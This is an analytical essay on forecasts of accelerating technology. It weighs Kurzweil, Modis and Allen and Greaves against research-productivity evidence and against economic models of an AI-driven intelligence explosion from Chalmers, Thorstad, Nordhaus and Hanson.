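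The method is also hard to reconcile with Modis's milestones. Short gaps between milestones meant rapid change, but short gaps between products mean that growth is running out. Both can be true only if the products on the truck are minor steps and the milestones are not. Kurzweil took shrinking gaps as a sign of acceleration, so the faster arrival of new products could not by itself show whose theory was right.

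A more testable part of Modis's answer, given in his synopsis, is that a new S-curve may pick up where the old one ends, but only after a lull in which things "regroup and reorganize themselves". Modis added in the 2012 chapter that periods of slow and fast growth should last about equally long. Kurzweil replied that computing had already passed through several technologies on a smooth path. Such a path is possible if the new technology starts to improve before the old one is finished, as transistors did while vacuum tubes were still in use. A chart that covers many powers of ten could hide a slow patch of a few years, but not lulls as long as the periods of growth.

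### Allen and Greaves's "complexity brake"

In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves criticized the forecasts on different grounds in an MIT Technology Review article, *The Singularity Isn't Near*. Allen and Greaves (2011) accepted that a Singularity might happen one day but thought it was a very long way off. Their main doubt was about software. They argued that faster computers would not be enough, because nobody could write a program with human abilities without a deep scientific understanding of human thought.

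Allen and Greaves argued that such understanding does not grow exponentially. The more deeply scientists study a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to describe it and the more complicated their theories become. They called this the complexity brake. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their view that understanding the neural structure of the brain "is getting harder as we learn more". Breakthroughs also come at irregular intervals, and sometimes a new theory forces researchers to reopen questions they had thought settled.

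A wiring diagram of the brain would not solve the problem either. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* reports their comparison with birds: a complete chart of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight, because one must also know how the parts work together.

The complexity brake is a better argument than Modis's because it doesn't assume a ceiling. In the general growth law it corresponds to a φ below 1, so progress slows in percentage terms but never has to stop. Showing that the brake is strong enough to delay the Singularity beyond 2045 would take measurements, and Allen and Greaves gave only examples. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015) found too little support in their article to judge its claims about the rate of progress.

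It also lists two alternatives to understanding the brain in detail: duplicating a brain or creating something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves's bird example suggests that the case for ruling these out is weak, because engineers built aeroplanes long before anybody could simulate a bird.

Kurzweil (2011) answered within a week or so in *Kurzweil responds*. He complained that Allen had apparently not read the book whose title he was parodying and had cited only the essay of 2001. Kurzweil also argued that the brain's design must be much simpler than it looks, because the genome contains all the instructions for growing it and these fit into a modest amount of computer memory. But a short set of instructions can produce something very complicated and hard to understand, and a growing brain also takes in information from the body and the outside world.

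Kurzweil had better evidence on software. In his reply to Modis the following year, he cited a case from the mathematician Martin Grötschel. A production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about one minute in 2003, a 43-million-fold improvement. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of 43,000. So software can improve faster than hardware. But the planners knew exactly what a correct solution looked like, whereas Allen and Greaves were concerned with a problem that nobody knew how to specify.

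Kurzweil shared Allen and Greaves's assumption that machines would reach human intelligence mainly through reverse-engineering the brain, and called this his primary thesis. The language models of the 2020s cast doubt on that assumption, because they came from training large artificial networks on enormous amounts of text. These networks owe something to neuroscience, but their builders did not have, or need, a detailed theory of human thought. Allen and Greaves may still turn out to be right about the date, but their reason for it has become much weaker.

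### How the dated forecasts turned out

Modis and Kurzweil both published forecasts precise enough to check. The table leaves out supercomputers, oil and Windows.

| Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|
| Modis: Internet use outside the US and EU levels off at 33% | About 64% in 2024 |
| Modis: Internet use has reached its ceiling of 72% in the US and will stay close to 67% in the EU | Above 90% in both |
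| Modis: US economic growth slows progressively from 2013 | About 2.5% a year from 2013 to 2024, up from 1.9% |
| Modis: transistors per processor grow less than eightfold and reach a ceiling by the late 2020s | About thirtyfold growth by 2023 |
| Modis: US deaths from AIDS level off at 2.3% of all deaths in the 1990s | Largely correct |
| Kurzweil: $1,000 buys the computing power of a human brain around 2023 | Short by a factor of 50 to 400 |
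| Kurzweil: people can return to a biological age of forty by 2024 | Wrong |
| Kurzweil: a computer passes the Turing test by 2029 | Not yet due |

The Internet forecast failed most clearly. Modis had expected the share of people online outside the United States and the European Union to rise from 18 to 33 percent in ten years. He knew that Africa, China and India would eventually add many more users, but thought they first needed better infrastructure and education, and he predicted about a decade of slow growth before the next S-curve. Instead, the number of users worldwide more than doubled between 2010 and 2020, as cheap mobile phones spread. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, estimated that 5.5 billion people were online in 2024. Even if that included everyone in the United States and the European Union, 4.7 billion of the remaining 7.4 billion people, or more than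 60 percent, were using the Internet.

Modis had strong evidence that growth in the American economy no longer followed a plain exponential. The chi-squared misfit was 1,112 for his S-curve and 3,250 for the exponential. Growth has been slower in this century than in the second half of the last, when it averaged about 3.5 percent a year. But Modis wrongly thought that the economy had almost reached the midpoint of its S-curve. After the midpoint, inflation-adjusted output should rise by fewer dollars each year. Between 2013 and 2024 it rose by more dollars a year than in the previous eleven years, though the earlier period includes the financial crisis of 2008, which makes the later growth look stronger by comparison.

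The chip forecast soon proved too low. Modis expected Intel's Poulson processor of 2012, which has 3.1 billion transistors, to confirm his S-curve. His limit was eight times that number, or about 25 billion. Apple's M3 Max, a laptop processor from 2023, has 92 billion, a doubling every two and a quarter years since Poulson. The M3 Max includes a large graphics unit and comes from a different manufacturer, so it doesn't strictly continue Modis's series, but it exceeds his limit by too much for those differences to explain. Growth could still level off in the late 2020s, but at a level several times higher than he allowed.

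Modis fitted an S-curve to AIDS's share of American deaths up to 1988, when many people expected the exponential rise to continue. The curve leveled off at 2.3 percent of all deaths, and the data stayed close to it for the next several years, before effective drugs brought the numbers down. Modis explained the leveling off as society regulating itself without conscious direction. He gave the same explanation for deaths in car accidents, which had stayed around 24 a year per 100,000 Americans from the 1920s to 1980. That rate has since fallen by about half, so the supposed equilibrium was not fixed. Society also wants more computing, so it has no similar reason to limit it.

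Kurzweil's forecast for computing power was also wrong, but in the other direction. In 2001 he put the capacity of a human brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second and expected it to cost $1,000 around 2023. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a leading graphics card in 2023, cost about $1,600 without the rest of the computer. Per $1,000, it performed about 5 × 10¹³ calculations per second at standard precision and 4 × 10¹⁴ at the low precision that AI programs often use. At the rate of improvement Kurzweil reported for 2005 to 2023, his forecast was seven to twelve years too early. This is further evidence against the extra acceleration in his 2001 formula.

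His record on medicine is worse. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) notes that in 2009 he expected rejuvenation to a biological age of forty to be possible by 2024, and that this did not happen. He now says that by 2029 medicine will add more than a year to life expectancy each year. Biology is a severe test of his law because applying the law there means treating the rate of change in computing as a guide to the rate of change in bodies.

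Kurzweil's best-known forecast, that machines will pass for people in a long and searching test, still has three years to run. Language models can already pass for people in short written conversations. In *So what is the singularity?*, Kurzweil (2005) also expected machines to match "the range and subtlety of human intelligence" within a quarter of a century, or by 2030. Most AI researchers in 2005 would have thought that far too early, and a forecast based on Modis's ceilings would have ruled it out.

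## Measuring whether ideas get harder to find, 2009 to 2026

Allen and Greaves claimed that scientific understanding gets harder to gain as it accumulates, but gave only examples as evidence. Economists have measured something similar by comparing the amount of research people do with the progress that results. Most of their figures support Huebner's view that each person's effort yields less than it once did. The figures don't support his belief in a limit to technology, and they are compatible with Kurzweil's smooth exponential curves.

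### The burden of knowledge

In *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2008) argued that as knowledge accumulates, people have to learn more to reach its frontier. Inventors can respond by studying for longer, which leaves fewer years for inventing, or by specialising more narrowly, which makes them depend on colleagues. For example, the engineer Ted Hoff conceived the microprocessor, but neither he nor his colleague Stan Mazor knew how to turn the design into a working chip, so they needed Federico Faggin.

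Jones looked for these responses in American patents from 1975 to 1999, and used a public website to find the birth dates of about 55,000 inventors. The average age at first invention rose by 0.66 years per decade. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, and it increased in each of 36 technological fields. Inventors who worked alone became about 6 percent less likely per decade to change fields between patents.

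Jones also compared fields, using the number of earlier patents behind an invention to measure how much there was to know. Fields with more underlying knowledge had larger teams and narrower specialists. Drug patents averaged 2.91 inventors, compared with 1.41 for amusement devices. However, the age at first invention was about 29 in almost every field. He argues that few people would train for extra years to enter a field that pays no better, so inventors in fields with more to learn divide the knowledge among more specialists.

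The comparison between fields is the more convincing part of his evidence, because it shows that teams are largest where there is most to learn. A general trend towards longer education could have raised the age of inventors without any burden of knowledge, and cheap communication could have encouraged teamwork everywhere, but neither would explain this difference between fields.

Great discoveries show a similar trend. NBER's *Great Inventions Come Later in Life* (2005), a summary of another study by Jones, reports that the average age at which Nobel laureates and notable inventors made their achievements rose by five or six years over a century, or about eight after he adjusted for changes in nationality and field. An ageing population does not explain the shift, because young innovators became less productive while those past middle age did not become more productive. Jones estimated that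 a person's expected lifetime innovation fell by 30 percent. He found no change in the age of record-setting athletes, who have no growing body of knowledge to master.

One objection is that a new theory can make old learning unnecessary. *Against the Burden of Knowledge* gives the example of astronomy, where replacing circular orbits with ellipses required none of Ptolemy's complicated machinery. Such simplifications happen, but if they regularly kept pace with the growth of knowledge, teams would not have grown in all 36 fields. The patents cover only 25 years, though, so they provide little evidence about rare, very large simplifications.

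In Jones's model, the burden of knowledge slows growth in the same way as "fishing out", in which people find the easy ideas first, so it is hard to tell from growth figures which is the cause. Huebner's two possible explanations, a shortage of inventions and the limits of the brain, are similarly hard to tell apart. A machine that could copy what another machine had learned would avoid the burden of knowledge but would still face fishing out.

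The anthropologist Joseph Tainter is known for arguing that societies collapse when the benefits of further complexity no longer justify the resources it requires. In *Complexity and the Productivity of Innovation* (2010), Strumsky, Lobo and Tainter used patents to measure the decline in the productivity of innovation directly. Between 1974 and 2005, patents per inventor fell by 22 percent while the average team grew by about half. In *Productivity of Invention*, Lobo, Tainter and Strumsky concluded that the usual optimism about future innovation "may be unwarranted".

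Much of the fall in patents per inventor follows directly from the larger teams, since two people who share a patent have half a patent each. The fall would be weaker evidence that ideas are getting harder to find if the shared patents were better, but a count of patents doesn't measure their quality.

### Growth per researcher

The most influential measurement avoids counting inventions altogether. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, divided the growth rate of a technology by the research effort behind it (this Jones is Charles, not Benjamin):

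research productivity = [(dA/dt)/A] / S.

A is the level of technology, and S is the effective number of researchers, which they usually calculated by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly educated worker. If research productivity were constant, doubling the effective number of researchers would double the percentage growth in A.

For the American economy as a whole, they measured A by total factor productivity, the part of output that more labour and capital do not explain. Research effort grew by a factor of 23 between the 1930s and the early 2000s, but total factor productivity grew more slowly at the end of that period than at the beginning. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 41, or about 5 percent a year. It halved roughly every 13 years, so the country would have to double its research effort that often to keep growth steady.

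These totals could be misleading if the economy makes more and more kinds of product, because researchers may be as productive as ever on each one but spread over more of them. Bloom and colleagues therefore also studied individual technologies and firms, where this explanation is much weaker.

| Case | Period | Yearly fall in research productivity | Years to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | 5% | 13 |
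| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 7% | 10 |
| Maize yields | 1969–2009 | 6–10% | 7–11 |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2015 | 3.5% | 20 |
| Listed US firms | 1980s–2010s | about 10% | 7 |

Crop yields roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. On the narrowest measure, research to improve maize and soybean seeds grew more than twentyfold from 1969 to 2009, without making yields grow any faster. For firms, the researchers had to use sales, employment or market value in place of a direct measure of technology. These also depend on competition and demand, so the firms are weaker evidence than the chips or crops.

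Research productivity fell less steadily in medicine. Bloom and colleagues measured the years of life saved per 100,000 people for each published clinical trial on cancer. This figure rose substantially between 1975 and 1985, then fell from more than eight years to just over one by 2006. A new line of treatment can evidently reverse the decline for a while, and a study covering only 1975 to 1985 would have concluded that ideas were getting easier to find.

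In *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, Clancy reviews these cases and evidence from other studies, and also finds that further improvement takes more and more effort across varied domains.

### Moore's law in numbers

If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, it grows by about 35 percent a year. At that rate, it doubled 21.5 times between 1971 and 2014, an increase of about three million times. The growth rate hardly changed, but Bloom and colleagues found that the effective number of researchers needed to sustain it had grown more than eighteenfold.

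If the number of researchers in 1971 is set to 1, research productivity fell from 35 in 1971 to 35/18, or about 1.9, in 2014. Research effort grew by 6.7 percent a year, doubling about every ten years. Each doubling of the transistor count took about 14 percent more researchers than the one before.

The figures also suggest how chips would have progressed if the industry had never hired more researchers. If the difficulty depends only on how many transistors engineers have already fitted on a chip, research effort held at its 1971 level would have increased the count about a thousandfold by 2014, instead of three-millionfold. The doubling time would have lengthened to eight years by then, so growth would not have been exponential.

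The eighteenfold rise depends on which companies' research is included. According to the blog Nintil, Bloom and colleagues tried several combinations, and estimated productivity falls much faster when Intel is included. Their main estimate lies near the middle of the range. Nintil's author wonders whether ideas got harder to find or Intel got worse at finding them. That is a fair question about one firm, but it would be a strange coincidence if seed breeders and drug companies had got worse too.

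Whether ideas are getting harder to find also depends on how progress is measured. In Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a commentator asks why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. Measured by transistors added, each researcher in 2014 achieved about 165,000 times as much as one in 1971. Neither measure is wrong, but only percentage growth shows how much research is needed to sustain the exponential trend that Kurzweil's forecast requires.

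### The ideas production function

Economists summarise the relationship between research and progress in an equation known as the ideas production function:

dA/dt = αS^λA^φ.

Here α is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how the output of new ideas depends on the number of researchers. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the output, while a lower value means that some researchers duplicate others' work. The exponent φ describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. As knowledge accumulates, the average researcher finds more if φ is above zero and less if it is below zero.

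Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

(dA/dt)/A = αS^λ/A^(1 − φ).

Romer (1990) assumed that φ = 1, so that A drops out of the right-hand side and a constant number of researchers produces constant exponential growth. Charles Jones objected in 1995 that research had expanded enormously without making the economy grow faster, and proposed a φ below 1. The denominator then rises as technology advances, and S^λ has to rise equally fast to keep the growth rate steady. In the long run,

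growth rate of technology = λ × growth rate of research effort / (1 − φ).

Steady exponential progress therefore requires exponentially growing research effort. The table shows how much the results depend on φ, assuming λ = 1 and initial technology growth of 2 percent a year.

| φ | Yearly growth in effort needed to keep 2% | Growth rate after 100 years of constant effort | Technology after those 100 years (start = 1) |
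|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 2.0% | 7.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.4% | 1.4% | 5.4 |
| 0 | 2% | 0.7% | 3.0 |
| −2.1 | 6.2% | 0.3% | 1.9 |

The φ values of 0.8 for chips and −2.1 for the American economy come from Bloom and colleagues' results. For chips, effort grew by 6.7 percent a year and the number of transistors by 35 percent, so 1 − φ is 6.7/35, or about 0.2. For the economy, effort grew by about 4.3 percent a year and productivity by about 1.4 percent, so 1 − φ is about 3.1.

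Progress has no ceiling in any of the rows, even the one for φ = −2.1. A record of slowing progress is therefore evidence of a ceiling only if it shows more slowing than a φ below 1 would produce.

The equation also reconciles Kurzweil with Huebner. An industry that keeps hiring researchers can produce one of Kurzweil's straight lines on a logarithmic chart while each researcher contributes a smaller and smaller percentage improvement. Huebner's series could show the same thing. He treated each event as adding a fixed amount to technology. If each event instead improved technology by a fixed percentage, steady exponential progress would mean the same number of events every year, and the rate per person would fall whenever population grew. Population growth alone would have cut that rate by 73 percent in the twentieth century, more than the 62 percent drop on Huebner's curve.

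Kurzweil's curves are less secure on this account, however, because they depend on a supply of researchers that cannot grow exponentially for ever. The share of people who do research can rise only so far, after which the number of researchers depends on population, whose growth is already slowing. If φ is below 1 and all researchers are human, slower growth in their number should be enough to slow technological growth.

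Sandberg's growth law also has an exponent φ, but no separate term for research effort, so his φ describes the whole feedback loop. That loop can be explosive even when the φ in the ideas production function is below 1, if research effort rises fast enough with technology. It did in Kremer's model of population, and it might again if AI did the research.

### Growth may be harder to find than ideas

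Most of the cases in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* compare research with its final results, so they cannot show whether researchers are having fewer ideas or the economy is making less of each idea. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* compares the situation to a driver who presses the accelerator harder without going any faster, which could be due to diminishing returns in the engine or to a handbrake.

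In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) measured ideas and growth separately. They used confidential US Census Bureau records to match American patents to nearly all private-sector firms with employees. In their data, research spending has tripled since 1977, while growth in sales per worker has stayed about the same. This agrees with Bloom and colleagues, but Fort and colleagues found no sign of a decline in the patent data.

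Fort and colleagues found that patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose between 1977 and 2017 among firms in the government's research surveys. Earlier studies had found a fall, partly because they covered only manufacturers or companies listed on the stock exchange. Manufacturers held most patents in the 1970s but less than a third by the 2010s. Among listed companies alone, Fort and colleagues also found a fall in patents per dollar, but not in citations or breakthroughs per dollar.

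Fort and colleagues then estimated how a firm's patenting changes when it spends more on research. Doubling research spending was associated with about 20 percent more patents in the late 1970s and about 40 percent more by the 2010s. These are correlations within firms, not experimental results. After accounting for each firm's research, they found a statistically significant general decline in patenting in only two of 18 versions of the analysis.

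Firms whose stock of patents grew faster also tended to have faster growth in sales per worker, and this link did not weaken over time. The slowdown after 2002 appears in factors common to all firms, which might include regulation, weaker competition, or firms learning less from each other's ideas. If firms were learning less from each other, that would still be a failure of innovation, but it would not appear in any single firm's patents.

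The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because they define research productivity differently. Bloom and colleagues measure percentage growth per unit of research effort, while Fort and colleagues measure new ideas per unit of effort. If φ is between 0 and 1, as in the chip industry, where it is 0.8, the number of new ideas per researcher rises with the stock of knowledge even as percentage growth per researcher falls. The studies do conflict for the whole economy, where a φ of −2.1 means that new ideas per researcher should have fallen steeply.

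Fort and colleagues also object that a different φ for every industry and period can fit any record perfectly. The gap between φ values of 0.8 and −2.1 supports this objection. Part of the gap comes from the choice of units, because a threefold rise in transistors per chip is routine, while a threefold rise in the efficiency of an economy takes most of a century. The ideas production function is useful for organising the evidence, but nobody has shown that it is a law with a single constant φ.

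Patents are the weak point of the 2026 study. *Beyond Patents*, in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that American productivity has grown no faster on average since 1984, although patenting has risen sharply. It also cites Anne-Marie Knott's finding that company revenue per dollar of research spending fell by 65 percent in 30 years. If patents had become cheaper to obtain or more useful in court, patents per dollar would rise even if the number of ideas did not. Fort and colleagues reply that worthless patents should have weakened the link between patents and growth, but the link held. They accept that unpatented ideas might matter more for growth and might be getting harder to find.

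Average research productivity may also fall because the research workforce is growing. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), as described by Fort and colleagues, argue that people who move from production into research differ in ability from those already there, which lowers the average. This decline would end once the research workforce stopped expanding, but the difficulty of finding ideas would remain.

Whichever of these explanations is right, the past record is discouraging for forecasts of accelerating growth, because several decades of extra research did not make the American economy grow faster. The remedy depends on the explanation. Better researchers, human or artificial, would help if ideas were scarce, but much less if something else prevents firms from turning ideas into growth.

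### Less disruptive papers and patents

In 2023, the sociologists Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* that the character of research had changed as well. They analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents with an index, known as the CD index, that shows whether later researchers still cite the work on which a paper was built. The usual version counts citations in the five years after publication:

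CD = (F − B)/(F + B + R).

The index is (F − B)/(F + B + R), where F is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. If six later works cite only the paper, two cite both and two cite only the references, the index is (6 − 2)/10 = 0.4. A value of 1 means that the paper has completely displaced its predecessors, since no later work cites them, and −1 means that every later work cites both.

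The average disruptiveness score fell by more than 90 percent for papers between 1945 and 2010, and by about 80 to 90 percent for patents between 1980 and 2010. Titles also used fewer verbs such as "produce" and more such as "improve". But the number of highly disruptive works per year stayed roughly constant. They became a smaller share of a much larger total, so the finding, like Huebner's, depends on the denominator.

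Holst and colleagues (2024) traced much of the decline to gaps in the citation data. If a database lists no references for a paper, B and R are both zero, and a single citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. Such papers are more common in the early years, often because their references are missing from the database. If 30 percent of papers score 1 for this reason and the rest average 0.05, the overall average is 0.335. If better records reduce the share to 2 percent, the average drops to 0.069, a fall of almost 80 percent, even if the research itself has not changed.

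Macher and colleagues (2024) found a related problem in the patent data, which left out references to patents granted before 1976. This omission made patents from around 1980 look more disruptive than they were, and much of the decline disappeared when the researchers added the missing references. Petersen and colleagues pointed to longer reference lists, which make a later paper more likely to share at least one reference with an earlier one.

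Park, Leahey and Funk replied in 2025 that the decline remains statistically significant when they exclude papers without references, even with their critics' preferred data and methods. They also argued that the data used by Holst and colleagues contain nearly three times as many papers without references as their own data. The reply makes it unlikely that the decline is entirely an artefact, but with tens of millions of papers even a tiny change is statistically significant. The dispute is about how large the decline is, and a fall of 90 percent now looks much too large.

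Fort and colleagues provide a partial check on the CD index because they identify breakthrough patents by wording instead of citations. They count a patent as a breakthrough if its wording resembles that of later patents but not earlier ones. The number of breakthroughs in their data rose sharply in the middle of the period, then plunged and began to recover, whereas the CD index suggests a steady decline.

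Even a real decline in disruption would be weak evidence of slower progress. Chip engineers multiplied the number of transistors on a chip three-millionfold by refining the same basic device for decades, and that work would score low on the disruption index.

### Early measurements of AI tools

If ideas are getting harder to find, tools that make researchers more productive could offset some of the difficulty. The best-known early estimate of this effect came from Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who reported in 2024 that an AI tool had helped scientists at a large company discover 44 percent more materials. In May 2025 the university announced that it had no confidence in the data or the results.

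Hao and colleagues (2026, *Nature*) compared natural scientists who used AI with those who did not, across 41 million papers. Those who used AI published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations. But the range of topics that scientists studied shrank by almost 5 percent with the adoption of AI, apparently because the tools draw people towards questions with plenty of data. The threefold difference probably overstates the tools' effect, since ambitious and well-funded scientists are more likely to adopt them. Most of the papers also predate the language models of the last few years, so the study provides little evidence about current systems.

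Paper counts are also a poor proxy for growth. If AI permanently tripled every researcher's output, and papers were a fair measure of ideas, the gain would offset about 21 years of decline in research productivity at the economy-wide rate that Bloom and colleagues found. After that, growth would again depend on adding researchers or improving the tools further.

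## Whether automated research could still cause an explosion, 2010 to 2026

Steady progress takes more and more human researchers. AI that did the research itself could escape this limit, because better software would also mean more researchers. Slowing human innovation therefore does not rule out an intelligence explosion. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes how diminishing returns slow progress, while recursive self-improvement, in which machines improve the machines that do the research, speeds it up.

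### The condition for an explosion

In the ideas production function,

dA/dt = αS^λA^φ,

research effort S normally grows only as fast as society adds researchers. Suppose instead that A is the efficiency of AI software, and that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so S rises in proportion to A. Replacing S with a multiple of A gives

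dA/dt = cA^(λ + φ),

where c is a constant. This is Sandberg's growth law with λ + φ as the exponent, so growth becomes hyperbolic when λ + φ exceeds 1.

Economists often express the same condition through the returns to research,

r = λ/(1 − φ).

In the long run, technology grows r times as fast as research effort. For any φ below 1, r is greater than 1 exactly when λ + φ is greater than 1. In that case, doubling research effort more than doubles software efficiency, which in turn more than doubles the effort.

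With λ = 1, each doubling of A takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. That is about 1.35 times as long at r = 0.7, and progress gradually fades. At r = 1.3 it is about 0.85 times as long. If the first doubling takes six months, the next ones take 5.1, 4.4 and 3.7 months, and all of them together take

6/(1 − 0.852) = 41 months, or about 3.4 years.

The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months in every row. Ten doublings multiply efficiency about a thousandfold. The first and last rows use the values of φ that Bloom and colleagues' figures imply for the American economy and for computer chips.

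| r | φ | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 (US economy) | −2.1 | 4.3 | 320,000 years |
| 0.7 | −0.43 | 1.35 | 27 years |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 years |
| 1.3 | 0.23 | 0.85 | 2.7 years |
| 5 (chips) | 0.8 | 0.57 | 1.2 years |

A constant number of human researchers can sustain exponential growth only if φ is at least 1. With automated research and λ = 1, growth becomes explosive if φ is above 0. When φ is between 0 and 1, growth under automated research therefore accelerates even though ideas get harder to find. At r = 1.3, for example, each doubling of efficiency cuts research productivity by 41 percent but doubles the number of researchers, so the growth rate rises by 17 percent.

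The calculation assumes that r stays the same, that research needs no extra computers, and that AI systems can do all of the research. Much of the dispute since 2010 has been about whether these assumptions are realistic.

### Chalmers's argument and Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Chalmers gave Good's argument a more careful form in 2010, in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*. He argued that human-level AI would lead to AI more intelligent than any person, and then to AI as far beyond the smartest person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument depends on his proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine 10 percent more intelligent than its designer can design a successor at least 10 percent more intelligent than itself, the gains compound with each generation.

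Chalmers's evidence was that small differences in design ability seem to matter a great deal. His example was Alan Turing, who could design a computer, whereas an average person could design nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer. Both replies seem right, and they leave the proportionality thesis with little support.

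Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, also attacks the growth assumption. He thinks the claim that intelligence will keep growing exponentially or hyperbolically over several powers of ten needs extraordinary evidence. He points out that world population growth was once hyperbolic but later slowed. He is criticising a strong version of the hypothesis, in which growth continues until machines control humanity's future. *Rebooting the singularity* defends a weaker version against recent philosophical critics, in which technology progresses rapidly for a period once AI systems can contribute to AI research. Doubts about growth over many powers of ten are a much weaker objection to this version.

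Thorstad argues that machines would face fishing out as much as people do, because it comes from the problem, not the researcher. This is correct, but the growth equation already includes diminishing returns whenever φ is below 1. An explosion depends on whether research effort grows fast enough to outweigh them. Thorstad's main example, the eighteenfold fall in the productivity of chip research, does not rule this out. The number of transistors on a chip rose about three-millionfold over the same period. If transistors had been able to do the research, the extra effort would easily have made up for the fall.

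His argument about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If engineers make nine-tenths of a process instantaneous but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. An AI system might write programs thousands of times faster than people and still have to wait for a factory to deliver chips. Such a bottleneck would limit how far an explosion could go, but it would not necessarily prevent one from starting. Making research ten times faster would still be a dramatic change.

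Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on the largest chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

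This argument depends on the units. The Elo scale for chess and Go is logarithmic, and a lead of 400 points means the stronger player's expected score is ten times the weaker player's. Steady gains in Elo points therefore mean exponential growth in the odds of winning. Nobody has found a natural unit of intelligence that would settle the matter, but the condition for an explosion doesn't need one. Each improvement in AI only has to speed up research enough to produce the next improvement sooner.

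### Nordhaus's economic tests

The economist William Nordhaus (2017) looked in American economic data for signs of an approaching explosion. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, a draft of a 2021 journal article, he defines the economic singularity as the time when growth passes 20 percent a year.

In his model, the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily producers can replace one input with another. If it is above 1 for computers and labour, producers switch to computers as these get cheaper, and capital takes an ever larger share of income. If it is below 1, labour becomes the bottleneck, and faster computers eventually make almost no difference.

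Nordhaus simulated an economy with an elasticity of 1.25, a constant labour force and capital that improves by 10 percent a year. Growth went "off the charts" after about 70 years. The growth rate eventually rises exponentially in this model, so output follows a double exponential, like the one Kurzweil described in 2001, but never becomes infinite. Wages also rise ever faster, although workers' share of income falls towards zero.

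Nordhaus then listed six tests of whether the American economy was on such a path.

| Test | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1? | Close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Is productivity growth accelerating? | It peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Is capital's share of income rising? | By almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive, but about a century away |
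| Is capital rising ever faster relative to output? | The ratio fell slowly from 1960, then stayed nearly constant | Negative |
| Is information capital a rising share of all capital? | Yes, mainly software and other intellectual property | Positive, but more than a century away |
| Is hidden progress in computing raising productivity in other industries? | Not in a broad-based way | Negative |

He also found that consumers were shifting their spending slightly away from the goods whose prices were falling fastest, which slowed growth by around 0.1 percent a year.

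The tests are good evidence that no economic singularity was under way by about 2015, but much weaker evidence about the future. Nordhaus got his dates, a century or more away, by extending recent trends in a straight line, although in his own model growth accelerates as the economy approaches a singularity. A feedback loop inside a few AI companies could also progress a long way before it appeared in national statistics.

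The model also leaves out automated research. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, notes that the rate of innovation in the simulation never changes. Nordhaus recognised that truly superintelligent machines might automate tasks faster than people could invent new ones, but he called this highly speculative and did not model it.

Another of Thorstad's reasons for doubt is that physical limits must soon stop growth. He points to overheating chips, factories that cost billions of dollars, and transistors only about ten atoms across. Nordhaus, though sceptical about timing, rejected this idea. He calculated that the energy needed for a computation had fallen about ten-trillionfold since the ENIAC, a computer of the 1940s. That fall may not continue, but the limits of one type of chip need not limit computing as a whole.

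### Growth modes and fits to world output

Thorstad's demand for extraordinary evidence is reasonable if large jumps in growth are extraordinary. The economist Robin Hanson found at least two such jumps in the history of the world economy. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) fitted estimates of world output over two million years with a combination of exponentials, which Hanson called growth modes. Output doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and would eventually double every 6.3 years under industry, making each new mode more than a hundred times as fast as the one before.

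Hanson then asked what another jump of similar size would bring. Including the earlier growth of animal brains gave him three past jumps to compare. If industrial growth sped up by as much as in each of those jumps, the economy would double every 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. He thought the change could well come within a century.

Hanson's curve fitted the record with an average error of 1.7 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best simple hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. His curve fitted better partly because its formula had more adjustable constants. Still, a history of separate jumps, unlike smooth acceleration, allows for long periods of steady growth, so the lack of acceleration in recent decades is not evidence against a future jump.

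The forecast itself is weak. Three jumps are a very small sample, and one of them is in brain size, which Hanson admitted was not obviously comparable with economic output. Also, in his preferred model, the industrial mode overtakes farming's contribution in 2020, when growth would exceed 5 percent a year. The world economy has been growing at about 3 percent.

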